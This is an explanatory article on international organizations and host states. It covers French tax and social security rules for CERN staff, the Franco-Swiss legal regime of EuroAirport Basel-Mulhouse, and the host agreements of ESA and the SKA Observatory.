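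Under French law, exempt income can often push a household's other income into higher tax bands, even though the exempt income isn't taxed directly. For some exempt income, France applies an "effective rate" rule, which works out the tax on the household's total income and then charges only the share that falls on the taxable part.

Suppose a physicist earns 80,000 euros from CERN after internal tax and 20,000 from renting out a flat, and a simple tax takes 10% of the first 30,000 euros and 30% of anything above that.

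| Method | Income that sets the rate | Tax on the total | Tax due on the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rate rule | 100,000 euros | 24,000 euros | 20% of 24,000 = 4,800 euros |
| CERN salary ignored | 20,000 euros | 2,000 euros | 2,000 euros |

France doesn't tax CERN salaries or count them towards the effective rate, which is the rate applied to a person's other income. The French tax authority's 2012 guidance states this, although its heading refers only to French nationals and permanent residents. Other staff get the same treatment, because CERN tells all employees with an internal tax certificate to tick box 8FV, which is for exempt income that doesn't count towards the effective rate, according to impots.gouv.fr's *Prélèvement à la source et divers*.

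The exemption for CERN salaries also reduces a household's French tax on a second income, because France calculates that tax as if the household had no CERN salary.

### Pensions lose the exemption

This favourable treatment ends at retirement. France taxes CERN pensions like other pensions, and also taxes the unemployment benefit CERN pays former staff.

UNESCO, the United Nations cultural body in Paris, challenged this approach on behalf of its retired officials. Its agreement with France exempted officials' "salaries and emoluments" from tax, and the two sides asked an arbitral tribunal whether this covered pensions. In January 2003 the tribunal decided that it did not. The French tax authority treats the decision as support for its general view that former international officials, apart from those of the European Communities, must pay tax on their pensions.

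In the 1955 letters, Switzerland agreed with CERN not to tax lump sums from a pension fund or payments for illness or accidents. Regular pensions are taxable, and so is any income from investing a lump sum.

Austria, by contrast, exempts CERN pensions under a 1989 agreement, according to GAC-EPA, the association of CERN's pensioners. The protocol lets each state decide whether to tax these pensions, so retirement is one of the few points at which moving to another member state could considerably change a CERN employee's tax bill.

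### Health insurance and social security

CERN has its own health insurance scheme, pension fund and unemployment insurance. The protocol exempts CERN and its employees from compulsory national contributions, on the understanding that CERN provides equivalent protection. Without this exemption, an employee might have to pay for two pensions and two health policies.

The unemployment scheme pays 70% to 80% of basic salary for up to 60 weeks. Claimants must have worked at CERN for at least six months without a break, lost their job involuntarily, and registered as job seekers.

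Swiss nationals found it harder to get the exemption. The state had excused some officials from its pension scheme because paying into two schemes was too heavy a burden, but in February 1991 a Swiss federal court ruled that they still had to pay for Swiss unemployment insurance. CERN objected that the ruling interfered with its independence and treated Swiss staff differently from their colleagues.

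Under the agreement in the Confédération suisse's *Echange de lettres des 26 octobre/4 novembre 1994* (1994), Swiss staff covered by CERN's own scheme have no longer had to join the Swiss state schemes for old age, disability, loss of earnings or unemployment since January 1994. They have three months to join voluntarily, and may choose either all of these schemes or unemployment insurance alone. CERN doesn't have to contribute. Anyone who later leaves the schemes can't rejoin while working for CERN.

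The same letters exempt Swiss employees' non-working spouses who live in Switzerland from compulsory contributions but give them a similar right to join. A spouse who stays out for twenty years may have a much smaller Swiss pension.

People who want to keep CERN's health insurance after leaving must apply within 30 days. Pensioners may keep it indefinitely, while others generally have up to a year or until their unemployment benefit ends. Former staff who stay in Switzerland also need the canton's permission to use CERN's insurance instead of compulsory Swiss insurance, and they can return to the Swiss system later only if CERN's scheme ends their membership. In France, CERN pensioners don't automatically join the national social security system or have to pay into it. But if they also draw a French state pension, they join the French health scheme and pay contributions on their CERN pension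 too.

### Where a spouse may work

A spouse's right to work depends mainly on nationality and the country where the couple lives. In Switzerland, a spouse who lives with the CERN employee and holds a legitimation card can get a "Ci" work permit. According to CERN's *Work permits for family members*, unmarried children who entered Switzerland before they turned 21 can get one under the same conditions. A spouse from an EU country may choose an ordinary Swiss residence permit instead of the legitimation card, but gives up the card's privileges.

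In France, spouses who are EU or Swiss citizens can work freely. Other spouses with a special residence permit need a work permit, which CERN requests from the French foreign ministry. According to CERN, the work permit can cover a salaried job, self-employment or a regulated profession. For a salaried job, the spouse needs an offer that pays at least the French minimum wage, according to CERN's 2015 notice.

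The difficult case is a spouse who lives in France and wants to work in Geneva. The Ci permit is only for people living in Switzerland, so this spouse needs a cross-border permit. CERN accepts that EU citizens and holders of a durable French residence permit may apply, but it doesn't count the special permit as durable. Its separate page on family work permits limits cross-border permits to citizens of EU and EFTA countries (the EFTA countries are Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). That looks too strict, because the Canton of Geneva's *Apply for a cross-border work permit* includes a procedure for other nationalities.

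### A household with two employers and three tax systems

Suppose Meera, an Indian physicist employed by CERN, lives in Saint-Genis-Pouilly with her husband Luca, an Italian accountant who works for a company in Geneva.

| Matter | Meera | Luca |
|---|---|---|
| Living in France | Special permit from the French foreign ministry | EU citizenship, no permit needed |
| Swiss papers | Legitimation card from the Swiss foreign ministry | Cross-border permit from the canton of Geneva |
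| Tax on salary | CERN | Geneva, deducted from his pay |
| French tax return | Leaves out her salary and ticks box 8FV | Declares his salary |
| Health insurance | CERN's scheme | French or Swiss insurance |
| Pension and unemployment insurance | CERN's schemes | Swiss schemes |

Luca's employer applies for his permit. He has to declare his salary in France as well, but France removes the double taxation, according to the *Brochure Frontaliers* (2024), a tax guide for cross-border workers. France usually includes the foreign salary in the calculation and then gives a credit equal to the French tax on it. If that method applies to Luca, his salary, unlike Meera's, can raise the tax rate on the couple's other income, such as rent.

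He must also make a formal and irrevocable choice between French and Swiss health insurance. Meera's CERN insurance may not excuse him from it.

If Luca were Indian too and held only a special permit through Meera, he couldn't take the Geneva job while living in France. He could ask for permission to work in France, or the couple could move to Geneva, where he could get a legitimation card and a Ci permit. An ordinary French permit would give him fewer privileges than the special one, but a durable enough one would let him apply to work in Geneva.

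Luca's nationality would matter again if Meera lost her job. If he were Italian, he could keep his home and his job, and Meera's marriage to an EU citizen would probably help her to stay. If he were Indian, they would both have to give up their special permits and would need new permits from the prefecture.

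## How does a two-nation airport work when it stands entirely in France?

EuroAirport Basel-Mulhouse-Freiburg is entirely in France, but it has a Swiss part where Swiss customs officers work and companies charge Swiss VAT.

The idea dates from the 1930s, when Basel was outgrowing its own airfield. After the war, France provided land 3.5 kilometres from the city and Switzerland paid for the construction. The airport opened on 8 May 1946, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des finances*, a report to the French Senate (Capo-Canellas, 2017).

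The treaty, the *Convention franco-suisse relative à la construction et à l'exploitation de l'aéroport*, followed on 4 July 1949. Article 6 makes French law the only law inside EuroAirport, except where the Convention or its annexes expressly provide otherwise.

### A public body under French law

The Convention set up a Franco-Swiss public body to build and run the airport. Saint-Louis Agglomération (2025), a neighbouring local authority, still describes the body as Franco-Swiss in a contract with the airport. The board has eight French members, eight Swiss members and two German advisers. The president and the director must have different nationalities.

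Two states created the airport by treaty, but it is not an international organization. The Convention puts it under French law and gives it no immunity. The director represents it in court, and its contracts follow ordinary commercial law. A builder with an unpaid invoice could therefore sue the airport in France, whereas CERN's contractors must go to arbitration.

The airport is also less independent of its governments than CERN, whose Council can outvote both hosts on most matters. The airport's board decides by majority, but both governments must approve the budget, the site plan and large building projects.

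France has the stronger position in a crisis. It directs air traffic, and the airport's commander is a French official who must apply French law. France, unlike Switzerland, may also suspend the Convention in a war or for reasons of national security. To do so, it must write to the Swiss government and pay for the airport's upkeep during the suspension.

Either state may end the Convention at the end of a financial year with six months' notice. If Switzerland leaves, France gets the installations on its soil for free, but if France leaves, it must compensate Switzerland for what the Swiss paid, less depreciation of at least 2% a year. For a runway that cost Switzerland 100 million francs, France would owe at most 60 million after twenty years and nothing after fifty. If one state leaves because the other has seriously breached the Convention, the compensation rules treat the state at fault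 as the one that left.

### Three sectors and a fenced road

The Convention divides the airport into a French sector, a Swiss sector and a common sector that includes the runways. A customs road connects the Swiss sector to the border. A fence separates the airport and the road from the rest of French customs territory, so people can drive from Basel to the terminal without going through French customs. There are normally no checks where the road crosses the border, but either government may carry them out in special circumstances.

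| Place | Customs rules | Police and guards |
|---|---|---|
| French sector | French | French |
| Swiss sector | Swiss, for people and goods travelling to or from Switzerland | Swiss officers, with police powers that the two states define separately |
| Common sector | French, or Swiss for aircraft travelling to or from Switzerland | French and Swiss guards under the French commander; only sworn French officers may formally record offences |
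| Customs road | Swiss, as part of the Swiss sector | French and Swiss police together |

When a parcel of medicine arrives by air for a company in Basel, French customs officers may watch it between the aircraft and the Swiss sector, but they can't charge duty on it. Swiss law applies once someone declares the parcel to Swiss customs, or tries to avoid declaring it. If Swiss officers seize it, they may take it to Switzerland. But if two warehouse workers start a fight while unloading it, French criminal law normally applies, because Switzerland's powers concern checks on people and goods.

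If officers from both countries want to seize the same goods in the common sector, the customs authority of the exporting country has priority.

Passengers can largely ignore all this. They choose a French or a Swiss exit after collecting their luggage. EuroAirport says they can also cross the border inside the departures hall with a passport or identity card, but they can't cross between the car parks.

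Switzerland may also grant airlines traffic rights (permission to fly commercial routes), as it does at airports on its own soil. About 90% of passengers travel with airlines that use Swiss rights. This authority doesn't include a general power over employment or company profits.

### Swiss employment contracts on French soil

Companies in the Swiss and common sectors had based their employment contracts on Swiss law since the airport opened. According to Swissinfo, a French court decision in 2010 meant that they might have to apply French labour law, which was much less favourable to employers on working hours, social security and redundancies. More than 70 companies operated under Swiss law, with about 3,500 employees, most of them French. Some companies threatened to cut jobs or move elsewhere.

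French courts had already refused to let employers rely on Swiss contracts in this way. *Application d'une loi étrangère au contrat de travail*, a guide by the law firm CMS, cites a June 2009 judgment by the appeal court in Colmar, which covers the airport's region. The court set aside Swiss rules on dismissal. The guide gives the judgment as a general example, not as an airport case.

The reasoning comes from EU rules on employment contracts. An employer and an employee may choose which country's law governs their contract, but the choice can't take away the compulsory protections of the law that would otherwise apply. That is normally the law of the country where the employee usually works, which for a mechanic at EuroAirport is France. If the contract has closer links with another country, that country's protections apply instead.

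On 22 March 2012, French and Swiss ministers signed an "agreement on method" with regional politicians and representatives of the companies and their employees, according to the Swiss government's *Signature of a Franco Swiss agreement at Basel-Mulhouse airport* (2012). The text, *Accord de méthode relatif au régime applicable aux entreprises du secteur suisse*, does not cover airlines. It refers to the companies' "closer links" with Switzerland, apparently to bring their contracts within the exception. That argument is weak for many workers, because three quarters of the people employed at the airport live in France and because the exception depends on the links of the contract rather than those of the company.

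The agreement lets each company continue its Swiss practices if it meets certain conditions:

- The salary must cover all the agreed hours, including any overtime supplements that French law would require.
- Working time must stay within EU limits.
- Before collective dismissals, the company must consult staff about avoiding job losses and finding new posts.
- If the two sides can't settle an individual dispute themselves, they must try mediation run jointly by the two states.

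French law counts hours above 35 a week as overtime. EuroAirport's *Nachtrag zum Arbeitsvertrag* (2020), a model addendum to employment contracts, uses Swiss thresholds of 45 and 50 hours. A mechanic on a 42-hour contract would therefore have seven hours of overtime under French law and none under Swiss law. The agreement allows the Swiss arrangement if the mechanic's salary is high enough to cover the French supplement.

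The signatories used a similar argument about dismissal. They considered employees' protection as a whole equivalent to that under French law, partly because wages were high. If a contract provided no dismissal pay, they treated part of the salary as an advance on it. This seems generous to the employers, because an employee who loses a job after twenty years may well have already spent that money.

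The agreement took effect on 1 January 2014. *Accord de méthode Arbeitsrecht EuroAirport* (Brutschin, 2013), a letter from a Basel cantonal minister to the companies, asked them to have every employee sign the model addition. If an employee refused, the company could consider ending the contract and offering a new one on the changed terms. The letter also made Basel's labour office responsible for enforcing Swiss labour law in the Swiss sector, including permits for night and Sunday work.

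### Sixty years of almost no tax

The tax problem began with the 1949 Convention. Article 14 of its second annex left how French taxes would apply at the airport to a later agreement between the two governments, which they didn't conclude until 2017. In the meantime, the airport and most companies in the Swiss sector assumed that they owed no French taxes.

The airport paid no corporation tax until 2015, although by then its annual profits exceeded 20 million euros. Most companies in the Swiss sector filed no French corporation tax return. Some reported all their profits in Switzerland, and others probably paid tax in neither country. The Swiss sector was naturally popular with companies, which had about 4,900 employees there in 2016, compared with fewer than 1,500 in the French sector. These figures come from Fuchs (2017), who reported on the tax agreement to the French National Assembly.

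The French tax authorities eventually audited Crossair, a Swiss airline that later became Swiss International Air Lines. Crossair also serviced aircraft and trained pilots for other companies in the Swiss sector. With the support of the Swiss authorities, it argued that France couldn't tax the profits from this work until the two governments made the agreement they had promised in 1949.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected this argument on 31 July 2009. The airport was in France, so French tax applied unless an agreement expressly provided an exception, and none did. Swiss customs powers in the sector made no difference. Crossair had to pay corporation tax for five years in the 1990s.

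Other companies responded, and by 2016 businesses in the Swiss sector were paying about 32 times as much French corporation tax as in 2010, according to Capo-Canellas.

In 2013 France also tried to apply all its aviation taxes at the airport. The airport estimated that this would have cost airlines with Swiss traffic rights, or their passengers, 14 million euros. Jean-Luc Reitzer, the local member of the National Assembly, recalled that companies panicked and threatened to move to Geneva or Zurich.

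### Who gets which taxes since 2017

On 23 March 2017, France and Switzerland signed an agreement dividing the airport's taxes between them. It entered into force on 28 December (Swiss Federal Council and French government, 2017).

| Tax | Rules | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation tax on the airport | French | French local authorities get the first 3.2 million euros a year; France and Switzerland share the rest equally |
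| Corporation tax on companies in the Swiss sector | French | France |
| VAT in the Swiss sector | Swiss | Switzerland |
| Tax on the capital of eligible companies in the Swiss sector, instead of French local business taxes | Swiss | Canton of Basel-Stadt |
| Charge on passengers departing with airlines that use Swiss traffic rights | Special rate | French civil aviation authority |

In 2016, the airport's corporation tax was 6.9 million euros. Under this formula, local authorities would have received 3.2 million and each of the two states 1.85 million. If the tax fell to 2 million, the local authorities would get all of it.

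The deal was a questionable one for the local authorities. Their 3.2 million matched what companies in the Swiss sector had been paying in local taxes, not what those companies owed, and the agreement doesn't guarantee that the payment will keep up with the airport's growth. Reitzer complained that it left out new investment, such as an 8,000-square-metre workshop then under construction.

Companies did better, with a standard VAT rate of 8% instead of the French 20%, although many aviation services were exempt in both countries. France needed the EU's permission for this because, as the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/320* (2017) noted, the airport is entirely inside the EU. Airlines with Swiss traffic rights had to pay a new charge, initially 1.73 euros per passenger. The ordinary French civil aviation tax was 4.48 euros for flights within Europe and 8.06 euros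 for longer ones. The new charge was meant to raise about 6 million euros a year, roughly what the French aviation authority spent on services for these airlines. The airlines had previously paid nothing towards those services.

### Why nobody tested the law sooner

Capo-Canellas concluded that the old tax exemption had no legal basis. The governments seem to have known this since at least 1962, when they acknowledged in letters that companies in the Swiss sector were in theory liable for French corporation tax.

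But hardly anyone had a reason to insist on it. The companies saved money, Basel had its airport, and thousands of people from the nearby French towns worked there. French tax inspectors also struggled to get information from the companies and had no Swiss help collecting unpaid tax. Capo-Canellas suspected that the inspectors had also held back for political reasons.

Reitzer blamed the previous French government for upsetting an arrangement that had worked well. Fuchs replied that no particular government was responsible, because the trouble had started with a tax audit. Fuchs has the better argument, because the arrangement was never very secure if one audit could overturn it.

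Written agreements exempt CERN's staff from tax, so they don't depend on the tax office choosing not to collect it. At the airport, French law applies to anything the treaty doesn't cover, so Switzerland and the companies in its sector had the most to lose from leaving the tax question unsettled.

Sixty years of practice still influenced the negotiations. By 2017, France had a clear court ruling in its favour, but thousands of jobs were at companies that might leave, and France settled for less than its own law allowed.

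The airport's labour arrangement is less secure than its tax agreement. France and Switzerland amended their treaty to settle which labour law covers CERN's contractors, but the airport's agreement on method doesn't amend the 1949 Convention and so probably isn't the kind of express exception that Article 6 requires. Employees who are unhappy with the result of mediation can still go to court, according to the Canton of Basel-Stadt's *Euroairport Mediation Centre for the Swiss Sector*.

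A case from outside the airport could affect its workers on Swiss-law contracts. In October 2024, France's highest civil court considered the dismissal of a man who lived and worked in France under such a contract. CMS's *Le casse-tête de la loi applicable au contrat de travail* explains that the court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether closer links with Switzerland could deprive such an employee of the stronger French protections. If the answer is no, an airport mechanic with a similar contract would have a good case for French dismissal pay.

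## How do the European Space Agency and the SKA Observatory run sites under separate host agreements?

The European Space Agency (ESA) and the SKA Observatory (SKAO), which is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, both have sites in several countries. None of those sites crosses a border, so it is always clear which country a technician is working in. But each organization has to keep its own rules consistent while every host government negotiates separate terms.

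### The rules ESA has everywhere

European governments signed ESA's founding treaty in Paris on 30 May 1975. The treaty merged an organization that built research satellites with one that had tried to build rockets, and it entered into force in 1980. ESA now has 23 member states and just over 2,500 staff, according to the *Étude d'impact*, a study that the French foreign ministry prepared for parliament.

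The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1983) puts the agency's headquarters in the Paris area. Moving the headquarters would take an amendment that every member state accepts. CERN's members can move its seat by a two-thirds vote, as long as CERN has another laboratory to move to.

Annex I of the treaty gives ESA the same basic protection in every member state. Its buildings and archives are inviolable, and it is immune from lawsuits and seizure. ESA's *Convention-Annex I* lists four exceptions:

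- cases in which the ESA Council, its governing body, has waived immunity;
- claims and offences involving ESA's vehicles;
- enforcement of certain arbitration awards against ESA;
- court orders that take money from a staff member's salary.

ESA's Council has to waive immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the agency. Each member state, like both of CERN's hosts, keeps the right to take precautions for its own security.

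Because ESA has many sites, Annex I requires that goods and services be able to move between them without charges or restrictions. A test instrument can therefore go from ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands to its British site without either country charging duty, even though Britain has left the EU.

In some countries, a treaty has no effect in the courts until the government puts it into domestic law. Britain did this for ESA's immunities with *The European Space Agency (Immunities and Privileges) Order 1978*, which repeats the four exceptions almost word for word.

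The Convention also requires ESA to make an agreement with each state that hosts an establishment. These agreements set local details, which differ between states. For example, staff count as high-ranking from grade A4 in the British agreement (UK Government, 2019) but from A5 in the French one. The French agreement gives high-ranking foreign staff the privileges of diplomats.

### Which ESA sites can replace one another?

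ESA gives most of its establishments a specialty. Some specialties need little more than offices and computers, while others depend on equipment that would take years to rebuild.

| Place | Main work | Could other sites take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | Headquarters and rocket programmes | Mostly, though the Convention requires a headquarters in the Paris area |
| Kourou, French Guiana | Launching Ariane and Vega rockets | No other ESA site can launch them |
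| Noordwijk, Netherlands | Designing and testing spacecraft | Partly, because companies and national agencies also have test facilities |
| Darmstadt, Germany | Controlling spacecraft in flight | Only a small part, because Redu is equipped for a few small satellites |
| Cologne, Germany | Training astronauts | Partly, at other space agencies' centres |
| Frascati, Italy | Earth observation programmes and data | Mostly, given time |
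| Near Madrid, Spain | Planning scientific observations and storing their data | Mostly, given time |
| Harwell, United Kingdom | Telecommunications and commercial uses of space | Mostly |
| Redu, Belgium | Ground station and cybersecurity | Partly, at other ground stations |

Article VI of the ESA Convention requires ESA and its members to make the best use of their existing facilities, and to check whether these would suffice before setting up new ones. This discourages duplicate facilities, which saves money but also means that a function may depend on one site in one country.

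Even sites that do the same work can't always replace one another. ESA communicates with distant spacecraft through stations in Spain, Australia and Argentina. As the Earth turns, a spacecraft moves out of one station's view and the next station takes over. If the Spanish station closed, the other two could cover only part of the day.

### France's late headquarters agreement

ESA has had its headquarters in Paris from the beginning, but France was the last of its European hosts to sign a general host agreement. For years the French government said that Annex I already gave ESA everything such an agreement would. Meanwhile, ESA signed agreements with the Netherlands (2008), Spain and Italy (2012), Britain (2013) and Belgium (2017). Its main German site already had one, dating from 1967.

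ESA asked again in 2016, when it was planning to move its headquarters to a new building, and pointed to the better terms that France gave organizations such as UNESCO. By then France was trying to attract international organizations. The two sides exchanged a first draft in July 2017 but argued for a long time about income tax and did not sign until 22 March 2023.

The Assemblée nationale's *Accord entre le Gouvernement de la République française et l’Agence spatiale européenne* (2023) is a single host agreement that covers both Paris offices, a site in Toulouse and ESA's facilities at Kourou.

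ESA has the exclusive right to use its sites and may fence them. French officials need the Director General's permission to enter, but they may assume they have it in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action. CERN and its hosts needed a separate agreement in 2016 to settle emergency entry for rescue crews. France must provide all the permits ESA needs, free of charge and without delay. If ESA asks, France must also set up a procedure to stop new buildings near ESA's sites from interfering with the agency's radio signals.

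ESA pays no VAT on its official purchases. Annex I had provided for this relief only on substantial purchases and "whenever possible". Staff and their families get special residence permits, and family members with these permits may work in France.

The income tax dispute ended in the staff's favour. Annex I lets states count ESA salaries when setting the tax rate on a household's other income, but France agreed not to, as it already had for CERN's staff. In a report to the French Senate, Ronan Le Gleut (2026) noted that none of ESA's other host agreements includes this benefit and called it a competitive advantage for France. It should cost France little, since ESA had only 375 accredited staff there in 2025, and many of them presumably have no other household income.

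Before making a decision that might interfere with ESA's work, the French government must consult ESA through a joint committee. The foreign ministry chairs the committee, which also includes the French space agency and the city of Paris. Either side can take an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators.

This agreement lasts as long as ESA has a site in France, unless the members dissolve ESA or France leaves the Convention. The two sides can also agree to end it for one site. Without ESA's consent, France can withdraw ESA's local privileges only by giving up its own membership. By contrast, either of CERN's hosts can end its agreement with CERN on two years' notice and remain a member.

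Kourou is a partial exception. ESA's facilities there are inside a French spaceport, and a separate agreement for 2023 to 2035 governs access, protection and safety. ESA has to follow French safety rules, which makes sense at a launch site but gives France more control over the French site that ESA would find hardest to replace.

The National Assembly approved the agreement on 20 January 2026 (Assemblée nationale, 2026), and the Senate adopted the same bill without changes on 15 April (Sénat, 2026). These votes allow the government to ratify it. Under Article 24, the agreement takes effect only when France and ESA exchange their documents of approval.

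### Waite and Kennedy: two programmers in Darmstadt

Common immunities can leave people working at an ESA site without the protection of local labour law. Two British programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, challenged this in Germany.

They started work at ESA's control centre in Darmstadt in 1977. A British company supplied them to ESA, which did not employ them directly. An Irish company later took over their contracts, and they also set up their own companies, first in Manchester and then in Jersey. Their work at Darmstadt stayed the same throughout these changes. In October 1990 the Irish company told them that their contracts would end that December.

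Under German law, a company needs a permit to hire out workers. If it doesn't have one, its workers count as employees of the business where they work. Waite and Kennedy argued that this made them ESA employees, so the end of the Irish company's contract hadn't ended their jobs. They sued ESA in the Darmstadt Labour Court. ESA claimed immunity, and they lost there and in two higher labour courts. The ESA Council refused to waive ESA's immunity.

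The two men's best argument came from the 1967 agreement about the Darmstadt site, in which ESA's predecessor accepted the German courts for disputes with staff who couldn't use its internal appeals board. The first two courts decided that ESA was a new organization and that this promise didn't bind it. That is hard to reconcile with Article XIX of the ESA Convention, under which ESA took over all of its predecessors' rights and obligations. The Federal Labour Court gave a safer reason, holding that the clause covered only the organization's own staff. Another company had employed the two men.

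They then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court. In *Case of Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the court accepted that they had never had a hearing on whether ESA was their employer, because German judges had considered only whether ESA was immune. But a state may limit the right to go to court if the limit has a legitimate purpose and is proportionate.

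The judges found the purpose legitimate because immunity protects an international organization from interference by individual governments. To decide whether the limit was proportionate, they asked whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and found two:

- They could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board, which is independent of ESA's management. The board had the power to decide whether they were really staff members.
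- They could have sued the companies that hired them out for damages.

The court also didn't want to force an international organization to defend itself in national courts over employment conditions set by national labour law. Otherwise, an organization with several sites might have to treat a programmer in Darmstadt as a permanent employee under a rule that didn't exist in Noordwijk.

On 18 February 1999 the court unanimously found no violation, and it reached the same result that day in a parallel case, *Beer and Regan* (European Court of Human Rights, 1999). The question was closer than the unanimous vote suggests, since the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, had split 17 to 15.

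The alternatives were weaker than a lawsuit against ESA. The Appeals Board might have decided that the men weren't staff and refused to hear them. Claims against the companies could at most have won them money, but they wanted recognition as ESA employees. Still, it counted against them that they had never asked the board. The judgment therefore gives organizations a strong reason to offer an independent route for complaints, but it doesn't require that route to be as good as a national court. In 2004, Swiss judges took a similar view of CERN's arbitration with its tunnel builders.

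### How the SKA came to have two telescope sites

The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) began as a plan for one enormous radio telescope, which Australia and South Africa competed to host. An advisory committee narrowly preferred South Africa, but in 2012 the project's members divided the telescope between the two countries. Australia got SKA-Low, which covers low radio frequencies, and South Africa got SKA-Mid, which covers middle frequencies.

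The split was partly a political compromise, but the project would have had to build two kinds of instrument anyway, because low frequencies need fields of small fixed antennas and higher ones need steerable dishes. The full design has 131,072 antennas in Australia, each 2 metres tall, and 197 dishes in South Africa, according to Engineering News' *SKA Observatory officially comes into being*.

Two sites cost more to run than one. In each country, the SKAO needs a telescope, an engineering centre, a centre that plans observations, and a supercomputer to process the data. The telescopes might have shared some of these facilities if they had been built on one site.

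Governments signed the treaty that created the SKAO in Rome on 12 March 2019, and it entered into force on 15 January 2021. The headquarters are at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester. The UK Government's *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2023) protects the three hosts in several ways:

- The treaty couldn't enter into force until Australia, South Africa and Britain had all ratified it, along with two other signatories.
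- The SKAO Council has to approve every host agreement unanimously.
- Changing a host requires a unanimous vote and then an amendment that every member accepts.
- No member may give notice to leave before January 2031, and leaving normally takes another twelve months.

A host can therefore veto the loss of its own telescope. However, the other members can unanimously expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, and an expelled host could no longer block an amendment.

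Like ESA, the SKAO has a common set of immunities in an annex to its treaty. It made separate agreements with its hosts, starting with Britain in February 2021. The UK Government (2021) called this agreement the treaty on hosting the organization in Britain. The agreement allows the SKAO, for example, to recruit staff from abroad and to import and export equipment.

### The Australian and South African agreements

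The SKAO signed both telescope agreements in October 2021, after its seven members approved them unanimously. As van Wyk (2021) explained in *SKAO signs hosting agreements with Australia and South Africa*, the agreements have a lot in common. Each government must protect its site from radio interference, and the SKAO must meet or exceed local and national standards for health, safety and the environment. Both agreements run until the SKAO has dismantled the telescopes and restored the land. They differ mostly because the two sites have different land, landowners and existing telescopes.

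| Matter | Australia | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Existing observatory on Wajarri Yamatji land | Land bought by a state research foundation, plus rights over private farms |
| Radio protection | National radio quiet zone | Three levels of protected area under a 2007 law |
| Local partner | CSIRO, the national science agency | SARAO, the national radio astronomy observatory |
| Local communities | Land use agreement with the traditional owners | Plans for local jobs and suppliers |
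| Existing telescope | CSIRO operates ASKAP at the same site | MeerKAT will become part of SKA-Mid |

**Land.** A host government that promises a site in a treaty may still have to persuade landowners. South Africa's National Research Foundation bought about 135,000 hectares for the centre of the telescope, but some dishes will stand much farther out, on three spiral arms, on land that belongs to farmers. *SKA-Mid Site, Access, Site Management, Host Country Deliverables* (Cheetham, 2022) lists 73 pieces of land with 54 owners. The government planned to obtain servitudes, or rights to use someone else's land for a particular purpose. By May 2022, ten months before construction was due to start, it had obtained them for only 26 of the 73.

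The SKAO's immunity also depends on how it holds its land, because its treaty protects only premises that it occupies exclusively. In 2022 South Africa planned to let the SKAO share the central site under a licence while the 64-dish MeerKAT telescope still operated there. The SKAO wanted a lease after the handover, so that it could occupy the site exclusively and control who enters. Until then, the shared land probably doesn't have full inviolability.

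Sharing the site also caused practical problems. Cheetham's list of risks included having "two decision-makers", one for MeerKAT and one for the new telescope. Builders needed to work during the day, but their vehicles and electronics could ruin MeerKAT's observations. The project moved the builders' camp farther away, redesigned its communication network and planned regular meetings to resolve conflicts.

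A mobile phone can drown out the faint signals that a radio telescope collects, so the SKAO depends on its hosts to control what other people do nearby. Its own immunity doesn't restrict outsiders. South Africa's law creates a core area at the observatory, a central area around it where the minister can ban activities, and an outer area where activities must meet set standards. These rules apply to both existing and new activities. Australia also has a legally protected radio quiet zone, according to the SKAO's brochure.

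CSIRO and SARAO provide the engineering and observation centres for their governments and employ many of the people building the telescopes. The SKAO signed staffing agreements with CSIRO in December 2022 and with SARAO in January 2023. Taylor (2023) reported that each country would need about 150 people to operate its telescope and that the agreements should last for the SKAO's planned 50 years.

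These arrangements give the SKAO experienced staff but make it depend on two national bodies that answer to the host governments. The treaty's definition of staff covers direct employees and people on secondment, so an engineer employed by CSIRO gets the SKAO's immunity for official acts only if CSIRO seconds the engineer to the SKAO.

The Wajarri Yamatji are the traditional owners of the Australian site. The host agreement sets out the obligations that the Australian government and the SKAO have to them. It also records that the government was negotiating an Indigenous Land Use Agreement, a contract under Australian law about how others may use the land. The parties signed that contract in November 2022, shortly before construction began on the site.

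For South Africa, Cheetham described mainly economic commitments. Infrastructure contracts included plans for local participation and ways to measure it, with priority for Carnarvon and three other nearby towns. The project also needed permission from the national heritage authority and had to follow an environmental plan. These measures can bring benefits, but they leave the towns with less power than the Wajarri, whose recognized land rights let them negotiate before anyone builds on the land.

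Each telescope agreement has its own monitoring committee. The Australian committee meets at least once a year and sends a confidential report to the SKAO Council (Ball, 2023, *SKAO-Australia Host Country Agreement Monitoring Committee Terms of Reference*). After a review, Australia and the SKAO may leave the agreement unchanged, amend it or end it under its termination clause. The committee may also consider how the SKAO's plans would affect its agreement with another host. This helps keep the two agreements consistent without a treaty between Australia and South Africa.

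### The state of construction

Both telescopes are still under construction. The SKAO held ceremonies at the two sites in December 2022. In March 2025 SKA-Low produced its first image, using 1,024 antennas, less than 1% of the planned total. In South Africa, workers are putting up new dishes around MeerKAT, and the SKAO will later connect MeerKAT to them.

The SKA Observatory is still gaining members during construction. According to the Assemblée nationale, France's parliament gave final approval for the country to join on 20 January 2026, the same day the chamber approved the ESA agreement.

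### Sharing the benefits and the risks

Separate, specialized sites let several members benefit from hosting. Australia and South Africa each got a telescope and the jobs and engineering work it brings, whereas with a single site one of them might have got nothing. Adams, Tiplady and Sgard describe how South Africa planned for these wider effects from the start, because hosting such a large project carried risks for a middle-income country.

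Member states can benefit without hosting a site. ESA places contracts with companies in each member state roughly in proportion to what that state pays, a rule called geographic return. By Le Gleut's figures, Germany will provide 23.1% of ESA's contributions for 2026 to 2028 and the Netherlands 2.6%, so Germany can expect a much larger share of the contracts even though the Netherlands hosts ESA's largest establishment. The SKAO has a similar rule for contracts, and it also gives members telescope time in proportion to their share of the project.

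The disadvantage appears when a site stops working. If SKA-Mid in South Africa shut down, SKA-Low could carry on, but it couldn't observe at SKA-Mid's frequencies. If the Jodrell Bank headquarters closed, staff could probably do most of their work from another office while the members decided where to put a new one. Losing Kourou would cause ESA a problem similar to losing SKA-Mid, and losing Harwell would cause a much smaller one. A state that hosts an irreplaceable site may therefore have more leverage than one that hosts offices, even if it pays less and has the same vote.

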